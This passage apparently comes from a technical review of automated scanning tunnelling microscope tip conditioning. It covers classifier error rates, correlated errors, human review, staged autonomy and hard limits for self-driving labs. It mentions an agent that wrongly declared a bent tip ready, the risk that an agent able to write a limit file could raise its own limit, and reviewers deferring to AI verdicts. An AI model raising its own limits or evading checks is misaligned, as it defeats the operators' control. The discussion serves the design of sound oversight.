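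Uncertain cases cluster in practice. In an example from Yon and colleagues, confidence was lower in areas of low contrast, around a stray line and near the real transition lines. A data set made up only of patches classified with high confidence would underrepresent the features the tuner is looking for, and a network retrained on it would get few examples of the hardest cases.

To correct for this, a laboratory has to keep the cases on which the classifier abstained and find out what some of them were. The imaginary survey has 140 such cases. If a slower measurement of 28 chosen at random found 20 tilted molecules, the laboratory could estimate that about 100 of the 140 were tilted, which would bring the estimated total to the true figure of 200.

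## Can repeated or independent measurements catch the errors?

Repeating a measurement catches errors caused by random noise, but not errors whose cause persists between measurements. After two images of the same tip, a different kind of test, such as a spectrum of clean metal, often adds more information than a third image.

### What repetition gains when errors are independent

Suppose a classifier is wrong about each image with probability $e$, and its errors on different images are unrelated. A majority of three votes is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability

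$$3e^2(1-e)+e^3.$$

If each classification is 97% accurate, taking the majority of three raises the accuracy to 99.74%, and taking the majority of five raises it to 99.97%.

A conditioning loop can apply a stricter rule and start measuring only after two "good" verdicts on the same tip. In the earlier notation, a bad tip then passes with probability $f^2$ and a good one with probability $s^2$, so

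$$P(\text{bad ending})=\frac{(1-p)f^2}{(1-p)f^2+ps^2}.$$

The table shows several rules applied to the hardest earlier case, in which only 2% of attempts produce a good tip and the classifier accepts 95% of good tips and 5% of bad ones.

| Rule | Good tips accepted | Bad tips accepted | Bad endings | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 95% | 5% | 72% | 15 |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 0.7% | 26% | 37 |
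| Two passes | 90% | 0.25% | 12% | 49 |
| Three passes | 86% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 58 |

Before any test, the odds that the tip is good are 1 to 49, and each "good" verdict multiplies them by $s/f = 19$. One pass is too few because it raises the odds to only about 0.4 to 1. A second pass raises them to about 7.4 to 1.

The two-pass rule needs few extra images, because the loop takes a second one only when the first is classified as "good", which happens in about 7% of attempts. Its main drawback is that it rejects almost 10% of good tips instead of 5%, and at this success rate replacing one takes 50 attempts on average. A majority vote of three keeps nearly all the good tips, so it may suit a loop in which needless conditioning does the most harm.

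Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Tip Conditioning for Scanning Tunneling Spectroscopy*, used a program to condition the tip of a working microscope by poking it into gold. The program stops when a classifier rates the tip "good" in two cycles in a row, which takes two to five hours on average. In each cycle, it finds a clean patch of gold, records two spectra there and classifies the second, because the tip tends to change during the first spectrum after a poke. If the classifier rejects the tip, the program pokes it 2 nanometres into the gold and moves at least 15 nanometres away for the next cycle.

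On 357 test spectra, the program's default classifier accepted about 67% of the good ones and 4% of the bad ones. If its errors in the two cycles were independent, the rule would let through only about 0.2% of bad tips, but it would also reject more than half of the good ones, which may partly explain why the program takes hours. Wang and colleagues add that the bad spectra their classifier accepted were not entirely unsuitable, and that such a tip might need only a few more mild repairs. But a nearly good tip that passes once is also likely to pass again, so the share of bad tips that get through is probably higher than 0.2%.

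DeepSPM's ten-image rule repeats the test only before a repair, which protects working tips from needless pulses but does little to keep bad tips out of use. At the error rates estimated earlier, requiring a second "good" image to end a repair would cut the share of repairs that end with a bad tip from 18% to about 1%, if the errors were independent. The average repair would grow from 4.9 steps to 6.7.

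### When the errors have a common cause

A simple model shows how quickly these gains shrink. Let a share $c$ of the errors come from a cause that affects every vote at once. With probability $ce$, all the votes are wrong together. Otherwise each vote errs independently with probability

$$e'=\frac{(1-c)e}{1-ce},$$

which keeps the accuracy of a single vote unchanged. The majority of three is then wrong with probability

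$$ce+(1-ce)(3e'^2-2e'^3).$$

The table uses 97% accuracy for the votes and the 95% classifier at a 2% base rate for the two-pass rule.

| Share of errors in common | Majority of three wrong | Majority of unlimited votes wrong | Bad endings with two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26% | 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 0.52% | 0.3% | 28% |
| 30% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 46% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 58% |
| 100% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 72% |

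If only a tenth of the errors have a common cause, the majority of three is wrong twice as often as it would be with independent errors, and bad endings are more than twice as frequent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. As the number of votes grows, the majority's error rate falls only to the probability of a common cause that makes each voter wrong more than half the time. Weaker common causes only slow the improvement.

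A related rule of thumb is that any number of votes with correlation $\gamma$ between them are equivalent to at most about $1/\gamma$ independent votes. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) derives this rule using an admittedly rough approximation. The rule describes how much the vote count varies, and it can underestimate the error rate. In the 30% row, the correlation is about 0.29, so by this rule unlimited votes would be equivalent to more than three independent ones. A majority of three independent votes would be wrong 0.26% of the time, but a majority of unlimited votes in that row is wrong 0.9% of the time.

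Tip classifiers seem to make many of the same errors across the lines of an image. In their study of partial scans, Gordon and colleagues trained a network to judge single scan lines as good or defective, with a balanced accuracy of 78%. Averaging its scores over all 128 lines of an image raised this to about 86%. If the errors on different lines had been independent, the average would almost never have been wrong. The model predicts the observed result when about two thirds of the errors are common to the whole image.

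Voting among networks improved accuracy even less. Gordon and colleagues tested it on three surfaces. For gold, they combined three copies of one network design, and the vote's balanced accuracy was 86%, the same as a single network's. If the three networks' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 95%. On silicon, a vote between two designs scored 78%, compared with 77% for the best single network and about 86% if errors had been independent. Copper showed the largest gain, from 76% to 80%. The labels probably explain part of the shortfall. If an image fits two categories but its label names only one, the test marks every network that chooses the other category as wrong.

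Language models can also make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models may also have lowered the majority's accuracy.

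The remedy for an error depends on its cause. A surface defect distorts every scan of the same spot, so the instrument should repeat the test somewhere else. Rashidi and Wolkow do this within one image by taking a vote over several dangling bonds. They report that voting raised accuracy from 97% to more than 99%. For any number of bonds, that gain is possible only if fewer than a third of the errors were common to all of them.

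Repeating the measurement elsewhere doesn't help if the training data are at fault. Wang and colleagues had only 90 high-quality gold spectra, so they mixed 25 of them in random proportions to make 1,000 artificial ones. They trained two kinds of neural network on the mixtures. Both had precision above 97% and recall above 99% on test data that included more of the same mixtures, but only 20 of the 90 real spectra passed. The networks had apparently learned to recognise traces of the mixing, so a vote between them would probably have failed too.

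Moving the tip also makes little difference when its condition is near the boundary between "good" and "bad", as with the slightly dull tips that may explain some of DeepSPM's clustered errors.

### Tests that fail for different reasons

A less accurate second test can be more useful than repeating the first. If half of the 95% classifier's errors recur on a second run, that run multiplies the odds that a tip is good by only 1.9, rather than the 19 expected if the errors were independent. A crude test that accepts 90% of good tips and 30% of bad ones multiplies the odds by 3, provided its errors are unrelated to the classifier's.

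Several physical tests are available in an STM, and each examines a different property of the tip.

| Test | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Current against distance | Unstable tips | Double tips; unsuitable electron states |
| Spectrum of bare metal | Electron states in the tip that distort spectra | Double or blunt tips |
| Image of a single atom or molecule | Lopsided or double tips | Unsuitable electron states; points too far up the tip |
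| Strength of lattice peaks | Loss of atomic resolution | Some double tips; unsuitable electron states |

Measuring current against distance is a quick way to reject an unstable tip, but it can't expose a double tip over flat metal. If a second point sits a distance $d$ further back, and both points have the same energy barrier, the total current is

$$I=Ae^{-ks}+Ae^{-k(s+d)}=A\left(1+e^{-kd}\right)e^{-ks}.$$

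The second point makes the current larger but does not change how fast it falls with the gap $s$.

A double tip can also produce a normal spectrum of flat gold, because both of its points draw current from the same electron states in the metal. The spectrum instead tests the tip's own electron states, and in the tin phthalocyanine study it ruled out most of the tips that had passed the image and current tests. The documentation for Scanbot, a program that automates STM work, proposes adding this test because the program's existing criteria don't cover spectroscopy.

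A spectrum can show a clear gold step and still have flaws elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that one of their models relied mainly on the range between −0.75 and 0 volts. They warn that their program may accept a tip with unwanted features below −0.5 volts or above 0.5 volts. The molecular peak of tin phthalocyanine, near 0.8 volts, lies outside the range that the model mainly used.

A small, sharp feature on the surface can show the shape of the tip, which Barker and colleagues call inverse imaging. Microscopists use single metal atoms or carbon monoxide molecules for this. A football-shaped carbon molecule is taller, at about a nanometre, so current can reach it from points further up the tip that would not affect the image of a low atom. These points produce "shadows" that can look much like the molecule itself, so Barker and colleagues judged only the foremost point of the tip on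 that surface.

The strength of the lattice peaks shows whether the tip resolves the regular pattern of atoms. A double tip adds two shifted copies of that pattern. If each point contributes half of the image, a peak at position $\mathbf q$ in the Fourier transform keeps roughly a fraction

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf d\right)\right|$$

of its strength, where $\mathbf d$ is the sideways offset between the points. An offset of one whole lattice spacing leaves the peaks at full strength, so they can't reveal the second point, although any isolated defect will appear twice. An offset of half a spacing removes the peaks along that direction.

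Cheng and colleagues' score averages four peaks, so it can hide the loss of one pair. The bent tip scored 46.0 with one pair missing. If that pair added nothing, the visible pair averaged 92, more than the 79.5 of a tip that the expert accepted. Scoring each direction separately would expose the difference. The score also doesn't measure whether a tip is magnetic. The accepted tip was magnetic, since its image contained the crystal's magnetic pattern, which repeats every two lattice spacings. A magnetic tip is useful for studying magnetism but could complicate other studies.

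Requiring tips to pass every test also rejects more good ones. If four tests each accept 95% of good tips and their errors are unrelated, only 81% pass all four. It makes sense to run the quickest test first and to leave out any that the experiment doesn't need, such as the gold spectrum in a survey that only takes images.

### Fixed rules or trained classifiers?

Barker and colleagues make a good case for fixed rules where little data is available. Their template method needs one reference image and about 20 test images to set the threshold, whereas their networks needed hundreds of labelled images. A user can see which part of the image matched the template and change the threshold without retraining. Silicon looks different at different voltages, but adapting the template method takes only one new reference image, while a network would need a new training set.

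The silicon tests showed that the method rejects more good tips, and it also needs a suitable feature. On bare copper, for example, the images showed only ripples made by electrons, which people also find hard to judge. The method also failed on DeepSPM's published images because they were too coarse, although the cross-shaped molecules in them should have made a good template.

Wang and colleagues argue for trained classifiers on the grounds that no unique criterion for a clean gold spectrum could be programmed. The simple rule they tried, which measured the difference from one excellent spectrum, accepted about 24% of the bad spectra, compared with 4% for their default classifier. But the step comparison in the later tin phthalocyanine study, also a fixed rule, accepted only about 4% of bad spectra. The data sets differ, so the comparison is not strict, but it suggests that the earlier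 rule was poor and that a better one may be possible. Both rules accepted only 53% of the good spectra.

A loop could also accept a tip only when both methods classify it as good. On the 7×7 silicon test, this combination would accept about 65% of good tips and 0.03% of bad ones if the methods' errors were independent. The errors may be correlated, since both methods classify the same image. Barker and colleagues' main text gives each method's totals but not the number of images that both got wrong, which a laboratory would need to know.

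### When to test again

A tip can pass every test and then change during the next scan. Averaging over scan lines reduces random errors but delays the detection of such a change. Suppose that each line scores 1 while the tip is good and 0 afterwards, and that the tip fails after line $m$. At a later line $j$, the average is $m/j$, which drops below one half only after line $2m$. In a 128-line scan, a threshold of one half would therefore miss any failure after line 64. A threshold of 0.9 would detect a failure after line 100 by line 112.

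Gordon and colleagues found that averaged scores responded slowly to tip changes, while unaveraged scores from single lines responded quickly. They suggest using the single-line network only to detect sudden jumps. A loop could then use a slower, more accurate classifier to judge the tip's overall condition.

Between scans, the best interval depends on how often the tip changes and how long a check takes. Let $h$ be the chance that the tip changes during one measurement, and let a check take as long as $k$ measurements. If the laboratory checks after every $n$ measurements and discards the whole batch when the tip fails, the share of time that produces usable data is

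$$\frac{n(1-h)^n}{n+k}.$$

In Diao and colleagues' tests, the chance of change per voltage sweep was 6.3%. At that rate, if a check takes as long as one sweep, checking after every sweep makes 47% of the time productive. Checking after every three or four sweeps raises this to 62%, and checking after every ten lowers it to 47% again. At a 1% chance of change, the best interval is about ten sweeps. These figures leave out repair time and assume that the checks are always right.

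Checking also risks changing the tip. Kolev and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by taking lower-resolution images, which shorten the tip's path over the surface. This is a reason to use small, coarse images for checks, as long as they contain enough detail for the classifier.

Some events, such as a crash or an unexpected jump in the current, call for a check regardless of the schedule. Any irreversible step also calls for a check beforehand. For instance, the controller should test the tip immediately before removing a hydrogen atom to extend a wire, because a later test can reveal a misplaced atom but can't prevent it.

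## What can human review catch, and which limits should hold without it?

Human review is most useful at the start and end of each repair, because a wrong verdict there affects many later measurements. A laboratory also needs to audit a random sample of accepted data, since a classifier makes some of its errors with high confidence. Limits on voltage, movement and repeated repairs should hold whatever the classifier or the reviewer decides.

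### Forms of review and their load

In its 86-hour run, DeepSPM took about 16,000 images, or 186 an hour, and made 117 repairs averaging 4.93 conditioning steps each. The table shows estimates of how many decisions each form of review would have required. The estimate for uncertain images assumes that a tenth of all images scored close to the threshold.

| Form of review | Decisions in the run | Can catch | Misses |
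|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before every pulse or dip | about 577 | Needless or badly chosen repairs | Bad tips that the classifier accepts |
| Approval at the start and end of each repair | 234 | Needless repairs; repairs that end on a bad tip | Tip changes between repairs |
| Review of uncertain images only | about 1,600 | Borderline errors | Confident errors |
| Random audit of accepted images | 200 | The overall rate of false accepts | Most short episodes with a bad tip |
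| Inspection of every image after the run | about 16,000 | Most visible flaws | Flaws that images don't show; damage already done |

Only approval in advance can prevent damage. But if the reviewer had taken a minute to answer each of the 577 requests, the run would have lasted almost ten hours longer, with a request about every nine minutes, day and night. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers judge less well when approval requests are too frequent or must be answered under time pressure. Requiring approval for every repair action would also miss false accepts, because they lead to no repair and so to no request.

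Reviewing the start and end of each repair covers both kinds of error with fewer than half as many decisions. It could have stopped the 16 or so unnecessary repairs, and a person would have reviewed the estimated 20 bad endings. At the end of a repair, the controller can continue without waiting for an answer and mark the new data as provisional until someone has checked the tip image, but it should wait if the next step is irreversible.

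Low confidence often fails to pick out most of a classifier's errors, so reviewing only uncertain cases saves work but can miss many mistakes. In the quantum-dot test by Ziegler and colleagues, more than half of the errors came from scans that the quality check had graded as high quality. A reviewer of uncertain cases would also not have seen the new LIGO glitch that the older classifier mislabelled with 97% confidence.

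How much human review a classifier needs depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. The second system probably needed less review because its confidence scores were better at separating its mistakes from its correct answers.

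Inspecting the images after the run is the most thorough way to find visible flaws, but at five seconds an image it would take 22 hours. It can remove bad data but can't restore a tip or a molecule. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch the errors of AI agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case, a study by Wang and Wang in which people could comment only on a coding agent's visible output. The agent never completed a full task, because many internal faults could produce the same output and the comments couldn't locate the cause. A microscopist who sees only the final image of a tip has a similar problem if the experiment needs good spectra.

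### What 200 images can tell

If an audit draws $n$ accepted images at random and finds that a share $b$ are bad, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{n}}.$$

If a reviewer audits 200 images and finds 13% bad, the same share as among DeepSPM's "good" images, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 8% and 18%. At five seconds an image, the audit would take about 17 minutes. Halving the margin would require 800 images.

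The sample has to cover the whole run. Two hundred consecutive images span about an hour and may all come from the same tip, in which case the reviewer learns little from them about the other 85 hours. Even a random sample often misses individual episodes. If a bad tip stayed in use for 42 images, a sample of 200 out of 16,000 would have only a 41% chance of including any of them. A laboratory that wants to find such episodes should add one image from after each repair. When an audited image is bad, the reviewer can check the images before and after it to find where the problem began and ended.

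The reviewer's own errors also distort the result, and they matter most when bad images are rare. Suppose that the reviewer recognises 90% of bad images and wrongly condemns 5% of good ones. If 5% of the accepted images are really bad, the audit will report about 9%, because it adds the good images that the reviewer condemned. With a recognition rate $d$ and a wrong-condemnation rate $w$, a better estimate is

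$$b_{\text{true}}=\frac{b_{\text{reported}}-w}{d-w}.$$

A reported 13% would then mean a true share of about 9%. To estimate $d$ and $w$, a laboratory needs some images whose tip states it knows from another test. Showing a reviewer the same images twice, as Barker and colleagues did, measures only the reviewer's consistency. A second reviewer can reduce wrong condemnations by checking the few images that the first one rejected.

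An audit of accepted images can't reveal false rejects, so reviewers also have to sample the rejected images, particularly those that triggered repairs.

### A reviewer inside an optimisation loop

Human review can also steer the choice of experiments. *Active oversight and quality control in standard Bayesian optimization for autonomous experiments* (Harris, Vasudevan and Liu, 2024) addresses a weakness in loops that reduce each spectrum to one number before passing it to the optimiser. A program that records only the position of the highest peak gave 415 and 418 nanometres for two light-emitting materials. By that measure the materials are nearly identical, but one spectrum had a strongly lopsided peak and the other had a second peak on its shoulder, which point to different physics.

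Adding a second Gaussian process to the usual one can help an optimiser avoid conditions likely to produce poor spectra. The first still predicts the measured property, while the second predicts the quality of the spectrum at untried conditions. The optimiser may choose only conditions where the predicted quality is above a threshold. The quality scores can come from an automatic comparison with a reference spectrum or from a person.

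Harris and colleagues tested the human version on artificial spectra, a third of which came from a region where they had added random distortions. After every nine steps, a person scored the last nine spectra from 1 to 10, and the program then avoided conditions with a predicted score of 3 or less. After 50 steps, it had placed the limits of the distorted region at 0.30 and 0.59, while the true limits were 0.30 and 0.60. It also recovered the underlying curve better than the ordinary optimiser, which kept sampling the distorted region.

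They then used data from an earlier automated experiment that had grown thin films of tungsten diselenide with a laser. A person ranked 108 of its spectra. In a simulation of 200 steps, the program explored 50,625 combinations of pressure, temperature and two laser energies, using quality scores from the ranking. With the second model, the program closely reproduced the reference map of film quality within about 50 steps. Random sampling did worse, and the ordinary optimiser hardly improved.

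Nobody reviewed spectra during a live run, and the simulation probably overstates what a reviewer would add. The ordinary optimiser always chose the most uncertain conditions, which drove it to the edges of the range, so almost any rule that kept it away from the edges would have helped. The reference map was itself a model fitted to the original experiment. A person who ranks spectra also tends to prefer strong, narrow peaks, which the experiment's target score rewarded too, so the ranking may have given the optimiser part of the answer.

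In the human version, a person reviews small batches and scores every spectrum. That is practical for film growth, where an experiment may produce only tens of samples, but DeepSPM would have given a reviewer nine images every three minutes. A wrong low score makes the program avoid the region, as any falsely poor result would, so the method can miss a real but unfamiliar phenomenon if the reviewer mistakes it for a bad measurement.

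### What reviewers have added in automated laboratories

Few direct measurements exist, and they show that people catch a useful minority of errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The person detected 12% of the sub-agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third. The person's corrections of other team members' errors made up 8% to 18% of all corrections. The lead agent introduced about half of all errors and caught nearly as many, including many of its own.

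These figures don't show what share of the errors the person would have caught alone, because the agents often corrected an error first. The count also appears to come from corrections in the team's records, so it would leave out errors that nobody noticed. The person introduced some errors too, mostly slips, misread status information and poor estimates.

AutoLabs, a program from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, turns written requests into instructions for a robot that mixes, heats and filters samples. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the instructions improved markedly when an expert systems engineer worked with the program. The engineer still overlooked missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a delay that disabled a timed experiment.

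The instructions were less accurate when non-experts answered the program's questions than when the program made the choices itself. The non-experts were not asked to look for mistakes, so this result concerns poor guidance more than poor review. The expert's misses suggest that software should check details such as whether every plate has a stirring speed, which it can do reliably, leaving the person free to consider whether the chemistry makes sense.

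In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026), three organic chemists reviewed an agent's finished work. The agent had measured 28 small reactions with a mass spectrometer and identified the product as a particular dye. The chemists agreed that the evidence fitted this identification. The team then made the dye by a known route and found that it gave the same signals. This test added more than the review, because the chemists had judged the same data as the agent and could have repeated any mistake it made.

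A person can also step in only when the software raises an alert. UChicago PME's *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* describes a laboratory that alerts researchers when its performance declines, so that they can change the strategy. The resulting polymer performed 150% better than those made with an earlier technique, but that comparison doesn't separate the researchers' contribution from the software's. An alert triggered by declining performance also can't detect a false accept that makes the results look better.

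*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems outside the laboratory in which computer-use agents did better with a person involved than alone. The users of those systems can usually recognise the outcome of a task, whereas a tip that has just passed its image check may still be unfit for the experiment.

### Deference and fading attention

A reviewer who sees the classifier's verdict first may agree with it without checking the image. If 13 of 100 accepted images are bad, an independent reviewer who catches 90% of them misses one or two. A reviewer who approves half of the images without looking, and catches 90% of the bad ones in the other half, misses about seven.

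The best evidence on human review comes from other tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could expose the particular fault. Looking at an image of a tip is also a generic check, and a reviewer who approved bad tips that way would feel just as sure. In the tin phthalocyanine study, nearly two thirds of the tips that passed the image and current checks failed on the spectrum of gold.

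*Autonomous Research Agents* describes a large behavioural study by Naito and Shirado in which people treated an AI as an authority that could predict their choices. The participants restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even after the predictions failed. This shows that deference can survive contrary evidence, but choosing between rewards is very different from judging images, so the size of the effect should not be applied to people reviewing microscope images. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the broader criticism that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks.

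A laboratory can measure how often its own reviewers catch bad tips. It can hide the classifier's output until the reviewer has answered, and mix in images from tips that another test has shown to be bad. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 such images, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. Twenty images are enough to identify a reviewer who approves nearly everything. The added images also make bad cases more common, which may help reviewers stay attentive.

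Experts also disagree about which images are good, as the accuracy tests showed. If two careful reviewers disagree about a tip, a physical test suited to the experiment usually resolves the question better than a third reviewer would.

### Permission in stages

Supporters of automation can reply that an agent can need human approval for some actions and not others. Cheng and colleagues first required their agent to ask permission before acting, then gave it more freedom as its training progressed. During training, the operator watched the instrument's display and the agent's messages, and corrected the agent.

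*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, turns this approach into six levels. A person controls everything at level 0 and approves each step at level 1. At level 2, the system acts while a person watches continuously. At level 3, it works alone within strict limits with a person on standby, and at level 4 a person checks in periodically. The paper describes level 5, full autonomy, as out of reach at present. A system would move from level 2 to level 3 after enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds, and would drop back automatically after an incident or a breached limit.

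Giving an instrument more autonomy as its record of success grows is better than granting full control at once, and each reviewed action can also serve as a test case for the classifier. But the record includes only the failures that somebody notices. If a loop accepts a bad tip and nobody checks, the operation counts as a success toward the next level of autonomy. Promotion should therefore depend on audited results, and reviewers should record their verdicts before they see the classifier's.

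A good track record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. Cheng and colleagues' agent had finished training when it declared a bent tip ready, and the operator had to overrule it. According to one of the agent's saved notes, a sequence of motor moves was safe on the iron telluride sample but dangerous on another. Permission to act without approval should therefore be limited to a specific action and set of conditions, and should lapse when someone changes the tip, the sample or the motor. Scanning can become automatic early, while strong pulses and long moves should need approval for longer.

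In practice, people seem to supervise most systems closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An average DeepSPM repair would take all ten steps, since it involves five conditioning actions and a new image after each.

### Limits that hold when the verdict is wrong

A fixed limit depends on something the controller commands or measures directly, such as a voltage or a count of attempts. It can therefore still limit the damage when the classifier is wrong about the tip, although it can't correct the classification.

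The simplest limit is a restricted set of actions. DeepSPM's network could choose only among 12 pulses and dips, so even a badly trained network could not have applied a stronger pulse than its designers had allowed. Limiting movement is harder, because a controller may have a record only of the movement it commanded. When Cheng and colleagues' motor jammed, 6,000 steps hardly moved the tip, though they would have moved it much further on a working motor. A travel limit should therefore use measured displacement where possible, and otherwise allow only small moves with an image after each.

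A cap on repair attempts protects against faults that conditioning can't fix, such as a bent wire. The next table uses DeepSPM's estimated error rates and assumes independent errors. The classifier accepts 4.4% of bad tips, and when the wire is bent, every acceptance is false. In an ordinary repair, the loop accepts about one tip in five.

| Maximum attempts | Bent tip wrongly accepted before the cap | Ordinary repair cut short by the cap |
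|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 36% | 10% |
| 20 | 59% | 1% |
| 50 | 89% | almost never |

No cap in the table works well alone. A low cap interrupts many ordinary repairs, and a high cap makes the classifier too likely to pass the bent tip by mistake. With a cap of 20 and a rule that the tip must pass twice in a row, both failure rates fall to about 4%. When the loop reaches the cap, it should call a person rather than switch to a stronger pulse, because the fault may lie outside the tip's last few atoms.

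Repairing the tip away from the sample area keeps debris and craters out of later images, and Cheng and colleagues' agent pulsed its tip at such a site. The distance does not protect the tip itself, which travels to the repair site and back.

Their software also blocked every command that could change the instrument's state unless the operator had enabled such commands. It checked each call against a list of permitted operations and recorded any refusal. After each permitted change, it automatically took the measurements the operator had linked to it and gave them to the agent before its next decision. If a measurement failed, the record showed the failure. An agent therefore couldn't skip the check after a pulse, although it could still misread the result, as it did with the jammed motor.

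Liu and colleagues counted how often such checks intervened. Before the run, a researcher approved the goal, the instrument method, the number of injections and the samples the agent could use. The agent could then work alone. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. The checks refused or postponed 12 of the agent's 465 software calls. One refusal stopped an injection that the researcher had not yet enabled. The others prevented duplicate requests, a duplicate campaign, conflicts over the instrument and an overfull queue.

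Those 12 refusals show that the checks worked on a real instrument, but most concerned scheduling, so they provide little evidence of how the system would handle a dangerous request. Liu and colleagues note that their checks don't assess chemical hazards. Nobody used the emergency stop during the run, so it remains untested.

The design also failed to prevent a change to one limit from bypassing the approval step. When the researcher decided to measure every sample, the maximum had to rise from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so someone edited the campaign record directly. The increase was harmless and the researcher had asked for it, but an agent that could write to the file storing the limit could raise its own limit, so the limit depends on that file's access rules.

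### How much of Safe-SDL has run on hardware?

*Safe-SDL* combines three mechanisms. The first defines the permitted operating range, for example by setting maximum temperatures and pressures. The second, called a control barrier function, slows the system as it nears the edge of that range. Let $h$ be the remaining distance to the limit. The controller allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h,$$

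where $\gamma$ sets how cautiously it approaches. Suppose that a tip is 10 nanometres above its lowest permitted height and $\gamma$ is 0.5 per second. It may descend at up to 5 nanometres per second, but at 1 nanometre above the limit it may descend at only 0.5. If a program requests a faster approach, the controller substitutes the closest speed that meets the condition.

The third mechanism treats each operation like a bank transfer that must either complete or leave the accounts unchanged. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the action, checks the result against the limits, carries out the action and confirms the outcome. In the framework's main example, an AI planner proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300°C, so the software blocks this, and the planner switches to adding it dropwise over 30 minutes.

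These mechanisms suit heating and robot motion better than tip conditioning. A barrier function needs a measurable quantity, a simulation needs a predictable action and a rollback needs a recoverable state, and the tip's apex meets none of these requirements. For a microscope, the framework could enforce limits on voltage, depth and position, but it couldn't certify that a pulse would improve the tip.

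*Safe-SDL* supports its case with other groups' safety benchmarks and descriptions of existing laboratories, but reports no measured hardware trial of the combined framework. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*. Its initial control program can communicate with devices and store their events, but systematic tests of hardware and safety "remain to be completed". They propose measuring how many hazardous actions the system stops, how many normal actions it wrongly blocks and how quickly it reaches a safe state after a failure. They also call for deliberate fault tests, because a record without accidents means little unless the system has faced hazards.

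Parts of the approach have run separately on real equipment, including in the systems of Liu and Cheng. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an experiment before it starts and again against the live state of the instruments. The team used it to run a conductivity experiment from start to finish in a battery laboratory at the University of Michigan. This shows that such checks can fit into a working laboratory, but not that they stop most dangerous commands.

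*Safe-SDL* describes a failure that no physical limit would have prevented. A reaction produced both the intended molecule and an unwanted one of the same mass. The mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish them, so the automated system continued to the next steps and ended up with a complex mixture. The laboratory solved the problem by adding nuclear magnetic resonance as a second kind of measurement.

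### When a limit blocks the remedy

Limits that prevent accidents can also block repairs. Cheng and colleagues had disabled software control of the motor's drive voltage for safety. When the motor jammed, the operator raised the voltage from 170 to 180 volts, a common remedy that the agent couldn't have applied even if it had identified the jam. In Liu and colleagues' run, the researcher wanted to repeat a sample that had given no usable data, but the software blocked the request because someone was operating the instrument directly. Blocking it was correct, since two users could have interfered with each other, but the campaign ended without a usable result for that sample.

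Conditioning shows the conflict most clearly, because pressing the tip into the surface is both a standard repair and the accident that a height limit is meant to prevent. A rule against any contact would make the microscope safer but rule out this repair. The controller needs a strict height limit during imaging and a separate maximum depth for repairs, which applies only at an approved repair site. Zhang, Wu and colleagues suggest that software may forbid automatic retries of irreversible actions, but this general rule could cause a similar problem because a conditioning loop consists almost entirely of such retries.

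A tight budget can also stop an experiment before it succeeds. Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements with different limits on the number of injections. The agent never found the best reaction with one or two injections, found it in two of three trials with four, and always found it with eight or more. In the single trial with enough injections for every sample, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best reaction only at the 21st sample. Whoever sets a limit should therefore consider how it will change the agent's strategy as well as what it will prevent.

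A laboratory can keep its limits firm and still allow exceptions if it decides in advance who may change them. In the case of the jammed motor, the agent could have stopped, reported that the same impurities were still in view, and requested a drive voltage of 180 volts for one short move. The operator could have approved only that move, and the software would then have restored the old limit and taken a new image.

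## How reliable must a classifier be before it runs without supervision?

The required reliability depends on what the instrument does with the classification. A classifier that accepts 5% of bad tips may be good enough for collecting images for people to check later, but one that protects a unique sample may have to accept fewer than one bad tip in 30,000. None of the tip tests described earlier is large enough to demonstrate that rate.

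Accuracy alone is not enough to decide whether a classifier can run unsupervised, because it combines false rejects and false accepts. DeepSPM's classifier correctly labeled 94% of its test images, a quarter of which showed good tips. If all its errors had been false rejects, it would have rejected 24% of good tips and never stopped a repair while the tip was still bad. If they had all been false accepts, it would have accepted 8% of bad tips. Given DeepSPM's estimated odds of a successful repair, about a quarter of its repairs would then have ended with a bad tip.

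### From costs to error rates

A laboratory can work out the rates it needs in five steps:

1. List every action that a verdict can trigger, such as starting a measurement, starting a repair or discarding data.
2. Estimate what each wrong action costs in hours, spoiled data or lost samples.
3. Count how often a run makes each decision.
4. Decide how many wrong outcomes the run can absorb.
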